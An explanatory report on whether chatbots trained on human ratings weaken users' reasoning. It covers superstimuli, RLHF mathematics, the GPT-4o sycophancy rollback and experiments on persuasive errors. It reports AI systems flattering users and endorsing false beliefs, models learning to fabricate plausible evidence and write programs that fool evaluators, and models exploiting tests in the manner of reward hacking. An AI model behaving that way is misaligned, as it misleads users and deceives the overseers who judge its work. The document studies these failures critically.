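# Do chatbots trained on human ratings weaken their users' critical thinking?

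## What does the claim say, and which parts of it can be tested?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, give advice and draft text. Companies train them in several stages, one of which uses human ratings. People judge answers, and the training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. This is a sensible way to make an assistant that people find helpful, but it also reinforces the many qualities besides accuracy that people like in an answer.

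Some writers go further and argue that such answers are a superstimulus, an artificial object that triggers a natural response more strongly than the object the response evolved for. They combine this concept from the study of animal behaviour with a fact about how engineers build chatbots, and conclude that heavy users end up reasoning less well on their own. The concept and the fact could both be sound without this conclusion about human minds following from them.

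### Eggs, beaks and teddy bears

The idea of a superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, comes from Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who won a Nobel prize for work on animal behaviour. From the 1930s onwards, Tinbergen and his students made crude dummies of things animals respond to, exaggerated particular features, and watched how the animals reacted. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett writes that birds that lay small, pale blue eggs with grey speckles preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster dummies with black polka dots. Barrett said in an interview with Rorotoko that the dummies were so large that the birds kept sliding off and had to hop back on.

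The other famous case concerns herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to make it regurgitate food. Tinbergen and a colleague, Perdeck, showed newly hatched chicks a series of slightly altered models of an adult's head and compared how the chicks pecked. The most effective stimulus they found was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which hardly looked like a gull.

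A superstimulus is an artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural one does, but the response no longer serves its purpose. A bird that sits on a plaster egg, for example, will never hatch a chick from it. Both conditions are necessary. If a bird preferred big eggs because they gave it healthier chicks, the big eggs would not be a superstimulus, since the preference would still help the bird reproduce.

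Tinbergen's earlier experiment on the colour of the spot did not find what textbooks say it did. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, describes how ten Cate obtained the original data sheets and found that they disagreed with the published accounts. The chicks had pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. Tinbergen later blamed his method, since he had presented the red model more often than the others, and adjusted the data accordingly. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) used replicas of the old models to run the experiment both ways. Red was not the favourite when it was presented more often, but it was when all the models were presented equally often. Tinbergen's adjustment was therefore right about the preference for red, though he had never run the experiment with equal presentations. The chicks also lost interest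 disproportionately in the model they saw most, which is a reason not to assume that superstimuli are addictive by definition.

The red rod result has stronger support. Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test it statistically, but Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, did so in a related species and found a clear effect, with chicks pecking about ten more times per half minute at the rod than at an ordinary model. Ross-Smith also added the rod's features to the ordinary model one at a time. The white stripes had the largest effect, followed by the red colour, while length and thinness on their own added little. A more extreme feature did not always produce a stronger response. Chicks responded most to rods about 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick, and less as the thickness approached 10.

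Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, took about two hundred fake eggs to a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the brooding gulls responded to size and shape but hardly to dots and colour. The polka dots in popular accounts may not have mattered to the gulls. Similarly, we learn little from calling a chatbot's answer a superstimulus until someone names the feature responsible (agreement, praise, fluency, confidence or length) and varies that feature alone.

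The second mark, loss of function, is hard to find in the gull chicks. Ross-Smith suggests that an over-attractive bill might make a chick use extra energy or keep its attention on the bill when it should be turning to the food, but neither effect has been measured. The chicks may even mistake the rod for a worm. Gull chicks eat reddish, segmented prey, and earlier researchers had noticed that chicks call out at models of a parent's head but peck at rods in near silence. Ross-Smith's experiments gave this explanation some support but did not rule out that the preference is just a by-product of the chick's nervous system. In this textbook example of a superstimulus, researchers have measured the strong response but mostly assumed the harm, and people could easily do the same when arguing about chatbots.

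Barrett extended the idea to people, who make their own supernormal stimuli, whereas animals mostly meet them in experiments. Barrett's examples include sweets, pornography, television, huge-eyed soft toys and war. A concept this broad risks explaining too much, and much of the case rests on analogy, but one example has data behind it. Teddy bears began with long snouts and low foreheads and acquired babyish faces over the twentieth century. When researchers let children choose, four-year-olds picked the bear with adult features almost two and a half times as often as the babyish one, and only six- to eight-year-olds preferred the babyish bear. Barrett concludes that the toy changed to please the people who buy it, not the infants who receive it. Products come to suit whoever chooses them, and with chatbots much of the choosing falls to raters, who may spend a few minutes on an answer that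 somebody else will act on.

Superstimuli have a learned counterpart, which psychologists call peak shift, so the argument doesn't require people to have evolved a response to text on a screen. Ross-Smith explains that when an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to one wavelength of light and not to another, the animal later responds most strongly to a wavelength beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. A similar effect with explanations is a conjecture, but a person who has learned over the years that clear, confident explanations tend to come from people who know their subject might respond most to an explanation clearer and more confident than any expert would give.

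### How ratings shape an assistant

Preference training tunes a model towards answers that people prefer, or that a model of people's ratings scores highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that has already learned to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, and it has three steps.

First, the developer collects comparisons. A rater, who may be a hired worker or an ordinary user, sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. (A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer can serve instead.) Next, engineers use these judgements to fit a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly a rater would rate any answer, so the company does not have to ask a person about each one. Finally, the assistant produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts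 the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Optimisation pressure is how hard this process pushes the assistant towards high predicted ratings.

Accuracy affects the ratings only to the extent that raters notice it and care about it. The reward model learns nothing from an error that a rater misses, and it will learn to favor compliments if raters like them. Some methods tune the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Developers also reward answers that a computer can check, such as a working program or a correct sum. Because present-day chatbots go through several kinds of training, it is harder to attribute any one habit to ratings.

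The claim about critical thinking concerns a side effect of preference training, so one could accept it in full and still think ratings are better than the alternatives. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, but he rejects the idea that progress in RLHF automatically means progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

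### The chain of four links

In this report, critical thinking means evaluating claims and arguments, noticing errors, and persisting long enough to reach one's own justified judgement. Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to an outside tool, such as using a shopping list instead of memorising the items. Over-reliance is accepting an AI's wrong answer when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. People often confuse offloading with over-reliance, but someone who uses a calculator for long division offloads without over-relying, because the calculator is right. Over-reliance also doesn't by itself show that a person's critical thinking has weakened, since someone who accepts a chatbot's mistake may still reason well without the chatbot later.

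The claim can then be set out as a chain:

1. Raters reward things other than accuracy.
2. Training amplifies those things in the assistant's answers.
3. The resulting answers draw more trust, agreement or return visits than ordinary sources do.
4. Users' unaided reasoning declines as a result.

The comparison with superstimuli covers only the first three links. A bird that sits on a plaster egg wastes its effort, but nothing in Tinbergen's experiments suggests that it becomes worse at hatching real ones. Some further mechanism is needed to explain how over-attractive answers would weaken critical thinking. The natural candidate is lack of practice, since people who accept answers readily do less evaluating of their own, and unused skills fade.

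The main rival account, the offloading explanation, relies on that mechanism alone. It holds that any source of instant, complete answers reduces users' practice at thinking, however it was trained. A blunt, accurate assistant that never flattered anyone would do the same damage, because its users still wouldn't have to think. If this is right, the fourth link may be true while the first three are irrelevant to it. The two accounts also imply different remedies. Under the offloading explanation, a company that changed how it uses ratings would not improve its users' reasoning.

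### Who argues for it, and who doubts it

Most advocates defend only part of the chain. The education researcher Punya Mishra comes closest to the superstimulus idea itself, calling chatbots perhaps the most sophisticated supernormal stimulus yet. He points to their social features: endless patience, perfect attention and unconditional approval, with none of the friction of real relationships. His *Irresistible by Design* applies the same argument to AI companions. But he blames deliberate design for engagement and does not discuss training on ratings, so his version omits the first two links.

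Other versions of the claim focus on training. The blogger Sean Goedecke says chatbots constantly validate users because training rewards answers that get a thumbs-up. He compares this to the tricks companies use to make a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* calls RLHF toxic for both models and users because people like praise. Its main example is a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew after it had praised people with evident delusions for stopping their medication. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. *Yes boss the AI that always agrees with you is not helping* cites a 2025 experiment to argue that RLHF makes answers look more convincing and so makes people worse at judging them. This argument doesn't cover what people can do without the chatbot.

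The United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* words the claim most strongly, presenting two research papers from 2026 as formal proof that sycophantic AI erodes people's grip on reality. A proof about an idealised user can establish that such erosion is possible, but finding out how much of it happens to actual people requires measurement.

People have questioned the claim for different reasons. In a forum discussion, *I can't tell if my ideas are good anymore because I talked*, the original writer worries about both sycophancy and dependence. A commenter replies that human advisers also dismiss many good ideas and support many bad ones, and are harder to question about their reasons. The writer concedes the point, which is fair because the third link compares chatbots with ordinary sources, not with an ideal adviser. Researchers have also objected to how others report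 their results. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a much-publicised paper on essay writing, came with a flat no to the question whether chatbots make people "dumber" and a request that journalists avoid words such as "harm" and "damage".

The sceptic argues that people went on thinking, often about harder things, after calculators took over arithmetic and search engines took over much of remembering. This is a reasonable ground for expecting the fourth link to be weak. But calculators were not tuned on ratings, so if they did weaken people's mental arithmetic, that would support the offloading explanation and count against blaming preference training. The comparison is also imperfect, because a calculator does not compliment its user or change its answer when the user objects. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), which concerns chatbots and mental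 illness, argues that chatbots' human-like manner and reinforcement of companionship set them apart from other technologies that influence belief, and that users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. The sceptic and the advocate disagree about whether those differences matter for reasoning.

### What would refute each link

The first step in the claim, that raters reward things other than accuracy, would be false if ratings depended only on accuracy. Evidence that raters prefer the friendlier of two equally correct answers is not enough to support the larger claim, because that preference does not favor inaccurate answers. The relevant test is whether raters still choose the more pleasing answer when it is less accurate. If they reliably chose the accurate answer in those cases, the argument would fail at this step.

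Testing the second link requires comparing the same model before and after preference training. A language model learns from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery and confident error, so an assistant might be sycophantic even if ratings didn't make it so. If sycophantic or persuasively wrong answers were no more common after preference training than before, then the training would not be amplifying them.

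Testing the third link requires comparing chatbots with human or printed sources, but much of the research compares one chatbot with another. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), for instance, reviews work in which a chatbot's warmth influenced trust more than its apparent competence did, and nudged people to accept its answers when they were unsure. That fits the chain, but it does not show that people trust a warm chatbot more than a teacher or an encyclopaedia. The link would fail if people trusted the chatbot's answers no more than equally accurate answers from such sources, agreed with them no more, and came back no more often. Even if the link held, the superstimulus label would be wrong if people preferred the tuned assistant and also made more correct decisions and fewer mistakes with it. The assistant would then have the first mark of a superstimulus but not the second, and would be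 better described as a good tool.

If people who had used an assistant for months reasoned as well without it as similar people who had never had one, that would be evidence against a decline in unaided reasoning. The study would have to be large and long enough to detect a decline big enough to worry about, and a null result from one afternoon in a laboratory is almost no evidence about habits. Finding a decline would still not show that training on ratings caused it. That would require a comparison with people who used an equally quick and capable assistant that had not been tuned to please. If their reasoning declined just as much, the loss could be explained by people offloading their thinking to an assistant, whether or not it was trained on ratings.

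## How can training on human ratings favour pleasing answers over accurate ones?

### What raters reward

Raters reward agreement with the user, but only modestly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on 15,000 rated pairs of answers from data that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had gathered to train helpful assistants. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those comparisons, and it was right for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time, so the 23 features predicted raters' choices nearly as well.

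All else equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. This was among the strongest predictors of their choice in every version of the analysis, though not always the strongest. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised it. Raters favoured both accuracy and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

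Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared three replies to a user who believed them: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing endorsement, which the researchers picked as the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, since a bare correction gives the user very little. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

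Crowd workers without internet access compared the endorsements with the explained corrections. They too tended to prefer the corrections and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so a liking for flattery doesn't explain their mistakes. More likely, they couldn't tell which answer was false, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would do little to fix that.

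People also reward features that have nothing to do with agreement. In PRISM, a public collection of conversations from late 2023, participants first rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, then scored several models' answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 of these participants said they valued with what they rewarded. On average, they rated the importance of factuality at 88.7 out of 100, just behind helpfulness. But length was the feature most strongly associated with a high score. Among answers to the same prompt, after adjusting for which model wrote them, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.93 points higher and refusal language with scores 2.14 points lower, while cautious phrases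 made almost no difference.

Participants seem to have had some idea of what they wanted, since those who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that other participants had found strong in it. But on average, their stated priorities did not predict how much weight they gave to the simple text features that Chen and colleagues had chosen to stand for each quality. Participants also perceived longer answers as slightly more factual and informative. They may often have been right, since a longer answer can contain more true information, but Chen and colleagues did not check the answers for accuracy.

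The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words long, so people were reasonably choosing somewhat fuller answers from a range of short ones. A problem arises if a reward model learns from such choices that longer answers are better, then applies that rule to answers far longer than any the raters saw. This would resemble peak shift, in which an animal responds most strongly to a stimulus beyond the one that earned it a reward.

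People also judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, according to work by Hosking and colleagues that Chen and colleagues cite. This is more worrying than a preference for long answers, because an assistant can sound more confident without being more accurate.

In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives a commercial example from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 model had placed second there, but it had entered a special version tuned to write long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The version Meta released ranked far lower. Lambert also sees some value in style. In the open models he compares, preference training often kept the same facts but turned a long block of prose into a definition followed by headings and numbered lists, which he considers easier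 to read and use.

### From a slight taste to a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can enlarge even a small preference for agreement, such as this six-point advantage, and when training will shrink it. They consider a user who has revealed a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it.

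The first step turns comparisons into scores. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r, its reward, and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Under the formula, two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A's score minus B's score equals the natural logarithm of the odds that A beats B.

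The next step trains the assistant to earn high scores without straying too far from the model it started as, which Shapira and colleagues call the base model. Training looks for the assistant that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(assistant, base model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is zero when the assistant answers exactly as the base model did and grows as the two diverge. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A small β makes departures expensive, and a large β lets the assistant chase reward. This problem has an exact solution:

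new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training on ratings, in this idealised form, invents nothing. It takes the answers the base model might already have given and makes the high-scoring ones more common at the expense of the rest.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 60% of the time and, for simplicity, that all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another. The odds of agreement winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. Training multiplies the odds that the assistant agrees by exp(β × ln 1.5), or 1.5 to the power β, where β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. If the base model agreed with the false belief 30% of the time, its odds of agreeing were 3 to 7. At β = 1 they become 4.5 to 7, and the assistant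 agrees 39% of the time. With the same rater preferences but β = 5, the original odds are multiplied by about 7.6, and the assistant agrees about 76% of the time.

| Base model agrees | Raters choose agreement | After training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 30% | 40% | 22% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 60% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

These values of β are illustrations, not estimates for any commercial assistant. The same arithmetic can also favour accuracy. In the middle row, raters choose the correction 60% of the time, and training almost eliminates agreement with the false belief. Which side of 50% the raters fall on therefore matters much more than how far from it they are, because enough optimisation pressure will turn a slight majority among raters into near-unanimity in the chatbot's answers.

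### When the scores vary

Real answers of the same kind do not all score alike. Shapira and colleagues therefore prove a more general result, which holds for any behaviour one cares to count:

change in the behaviour's frequency = Cov(behaviour, exp(β × reward)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together across the base model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher exp(β × reward) on average than other answers. In the example with β = 1 and a score of zero for corrections, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105 and Z is 1.15. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.09, the rise in agreement from 30% to 39%.

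The product in that calculation, here 0.3 × 0.7, is largest when the base model agrees with users about as often as it corrects them, and close to zero when it nearly always does one or the other. Training therefore has little agreement to amplify in a model that reliably corrects users. But strong training pressure can make even rare agreement common, as the last row of the table shows.

When training pressure is weak, agreement increases only if the mean reward gap, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones, is positive. If the reward model fits the ratings perfectly, the gap is positive when the average log-odds of agreement beating correction are positive. The gap can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement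 wins 54% of all comparisons, but the absurd answer's very low score brings the average gap just below zero, so weak training would reduce agreement.

When a chatbot is trained heavily on ratings, the highest-scoring answers largely determine how it behaves. A few exceptionally well-rated answers can reverse a trend towards agreement if they correct users, or a trend towards accuracy if they endorse users' views. A company that measured only average scores could therefore misjudge the effect of heavy training.

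A developer can also select for high reward without training the model. In best-of-N selection, the base model writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching covariance result for this method, but here only the ranking of the scores matters. If every agreeing answer in the example scored even slightly above every correction, the user would see an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N answers agreed. That happens 76% of the time with four answers and 99.7% of the time with sixteen. In practice, the scores of agreeing answers and corrections overlap, so the effect is smaller.

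Optimising for ratings can improve answers at first. Lambert describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who had a large reward model stand in for true human preferences and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As they optimised answers against a small model, its scores kept climbing. The large model's scores rose at first because the answers were improving, then levelled off and fell as the optimisation began to exploit the small model's mistakes. The KL term in the objective exists largely to stop training before that point.

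### How often agreement scores higher

Whether this happens in practice depends on how real reward models score answers. Shapira and colleagues took questions from standard tests of factual knowledge and added a user's mistaken opinion. For instance, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think the answer is yes but are not sure. In other prompts, the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and three publicly available reward models scored them.

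On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Training would push towards agreement on those prompts and towards correction on the other 60–70%, but the share doesn't measure how often an assistant would agree with false beliefs.

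The researchers then checked whether the gap predicted behaviour, using best-of-N selection on answers from a different model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. An openly available Llama 3 model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, across the whole set of prompts. This comparison is the most direct evidence on whether training amplifies sycophancy, but it covers only one pair of models.

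Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the 30–40% figure. They produced the two sets of answers by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and the supportive instruction may have made the answers warmer or more assertive as well as more agreeable. They did not control for length or tone, so some of the gap may come from style. Nobody has published the same measurement for the much larger reward models, trained on private data, that companies often use.

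The proposed remedy follows from the mathematics. During training, the developer subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among its correcting answers. In the worked example, λ is ln 1.5, which equals the reward gap, and the assistant still agrees 30% of the time however strong the pressure. Of all the assistants that agree no more than the base model did, this one is closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the benefits of the ratings.

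However, it does not bring agreement below 30%, and it requires the developer to detect both that the user believes something false and that the answer endorses it. Answers often endorse a false belief through what they leave out, and an assistant trained against a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their minimal penalty. They point to Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection in 2024 with a cruder version of the same idea.

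### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI released over two days from 24 April 2025 and then withdrew. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

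OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written guidelines, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

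This account is more cautious than the popular one, in which the thumbs-up button simply taught ChatGPT to flatter. OpenAI did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs data. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem more broadly to the company's excessive focus on short-term feedback. Lambert goes further and thinks the user signal overpowered the others, because reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever objective is easiest to improve. His explanation is plausible and fits the mathematics above, but he offers it as an intuition.

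Users' preferences affected the decision to release the model as well as its training. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests looked good. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone. None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Choosing between versions of a model by how much users like them is a form of best-of-N selection, applied to whole assistants instead of single answers. A company could therefore remove every thumbs-up from its training data and still select for flattery when it decides what to release.

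OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The tests address the problem directly. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate thumbs-up because people may tire of flattery or discover that advice was bad, but it does not reflect mistakes they never notice.

### Rating answers to one's own questions

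In the thumbs-up data, the person who asked the question also judged the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophantic reward models than ratings by strangers do. A rater who doesn't share the user's belief might still favour agreement because it seems kind or saves the user's face. A rater who does share the belief might also favour agreement because the answer matches what they already think. People who ask a question under a misconception also rate the answer under it, whereas a stranger often won't share the misconception.

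The GPT-4o episode fits this conjecture but does not test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Researchers could test it directly and cheaply by having the people who wrote a set of prompts and a group of strangers rate the same answers, training one reward model on each set of ratings, and comparing how strongly each model favours agreement over correction. If the conjecture is right, the shift from hired raters to feedback from ordinary users would make assistants more sycophantic even if nobody's tastes changed.

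Having strangers rate the answers removes one source of bias but doesn't guarantee accuracy. As Sharma's crowd workers showed, strangers can fail to recognise a false answer on a subject they know nothing about. The person who wrote the prompt may be an expert, or may have tried the advice and seen it fail.

### Models that flatter before anyone has rated them

Sycophancy also appears without ratings, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they cause it. Human writing that starts with a particular slant usually keeps it, so a model that has only learned to predict the next word may agree with a user because agreement typically comes next. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of its reinforcement learning and concluded that earlier training had probably contributed to it. Shapira and colleagues note that larger models also tend to be more sycophantic, which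 ratings alone would not explain.

This refutes the idea that ratings create sycophancy, but it doesn't contradict the mechanism above. The formula multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Training can make the model agree with false beliefs more often only if the base model already agrees with them some of the time.

Optimising for ratings can raise or lower that starting level. Claude 2's reward model had opposite effects on one kind of sycophancy, depending on how it was used. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude, the chosen answers became less likely to adopt the user's mistaken guess or to repeat the user's error about who had written a poem. During reinforcement learning with the same reward model, repeating such errors became more common, as did praising an argument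 more when the user had claimed to like it.

Sharma and colleagues also gave the reward model inputs in which the user began by explicitly asking for truthful answers. Choosing answers by these scores consistently produced less sycophancy than choosing by the ordinary scores. The reward model could evidently distinguish flattery from truth better than its ordinary scores suggested. They add that reinforcement learning should have trained sycophancy out if the ordinary scores had strongly penalised it, but it did not. Ratings can therefore contribute to sycophancy by failing to remove a habit the model had already picked up from human writing, even where they did not strengthen it.

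Telling raters to watch for flattery and showing them examples would probably work for flattery that any attentive person can spot, such as lavish praise for a bad poem. It would help less with the hard misconceptions, where the raters could not reliably identify the truth even though they had every reason to choose it.

### How companies train assistants in 2026

The early experiments studied assistants whose training relied heavily on human comparisons, and developers have since added many other methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says that training after the initial stage of learning from text was meant to instil the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Researchers at Anthropic have found that training a model on documents about the constitution, or on stories about AIs behaving well, improved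 its alignment, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Anthropic still uses human ratings, and the same system card mentions crowd workers who help to improve the models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials for the later stages of training, along with examples of instructions and data for reinforcement learning. Google repeated the list in July 2026.

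OpenAI's documents are less explicit about the use of human ratings. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in September to meet European rules, states that the company may train the model on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings. It also lists text generated by earlier OpenAI models and examples of office work by experienced professionals. The summary does not mention ratings or the thumbs-up button, but interactions could include them. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI reports alignment improvements ranging from the mix of data in the initial training to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. That grading might involve people, written rules or other models.

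Ratings remain part of training at Anthropic and Google, and possibly at OpenAI, but none of these documents gives the proportions. OpenAI believes the GPT-4o update went wrong because a new signal and other changes weakened the influence of its main signal, so the proportions matter. We can't assume that a 2026 assistant is as sycophantic as Claude 2 was, or that the problem disappeared when companies began to write constitutions.

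Replacing human raters with models that apply written principles should help, and Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports this. But models used as judges share several human biases, including a preference for long answers, according to research reviewed by Chen and colleagues. Developers also often train these judges to imitate human ratings, which can bring the bias back.

Training on answers that a computer can check removes the rater's taste, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Lambert describes a different problem with this method: models learn to exploit the tests instead of solving the task. It also covers only questions that a computer can mark. Ratings, written principles or a model's judgement still shape the answers to questions such as whether to leave a job or whether an essay's argument holds up. Users are also least able to check whether the assistant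 is right or merely agreeable on such questions.

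## Does training on ratings make assistants more convincing when they are wrong?

An assistant can get a high rating for a wrong answer by flattering the user or by arguing well. Arguing well may be worse, because a good argument can mislead even someone who has no opinion to flatter. Most of the evidence that preference training makes wrong answers more convincing comes from a 2024 experiment on two small models, and other researchers have since found serious problems with how one of those models was trained.

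### Wrong answers that pass inspection

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward depends on whether an answer is correct. The human reward depends on whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for that person, usually a reward model. Training on the stand-in could raise people's approval without changing how often answers are correct.

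The researchers chose two tasks on which they could check correctness. In the reading task, drawn from the QuALITY dataset, a model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, drawn from the APPS collection of problems, a program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average. The researchers used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with about 7 billion parameters.

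The researchers trained the reading model in two separate ways, one using a general reward model fitted to visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, and the other using a task-specific reward model fitted to people's judgements of arguments about similar reading passages. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how their evaluators worked. Evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the training reward checked only whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This crude rule matched a human's verdict almost as well as two humans' verdicts matched each other.

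Thirty-five readers hired through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then judged the answers. They had three minutes for each, with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

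| Training reward | Change in approval of all outputs | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had two possible answers, so the model argued for the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument changed. Training with the general reward raised the share of these wrong answers that were accepted from 47% to 70%.

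The evaluators put as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the untrained model's. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes when judging the trained model's work.

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had fooled them. The reading model fabricated evidence both before and after training, but the earlier fabrications were sometimes nonsensical, while the later ones were plausible statistics and quotations. Before training, the model's argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. Training made its arguments support one answer throughout and made their logical errors subtler.

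The wrong programs changed in a similar way. They had fewer separate, labelled parts and their logic was more tangled, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that programmers look for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's own tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program was laid out clearly and passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it failed the first test the evaluator tried.

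Another comparison suggests that the reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself. When the researchers trained the same models on the true reward, correctness improved and the acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. On the reading task, this training did not improve the model's explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

### What the training left out

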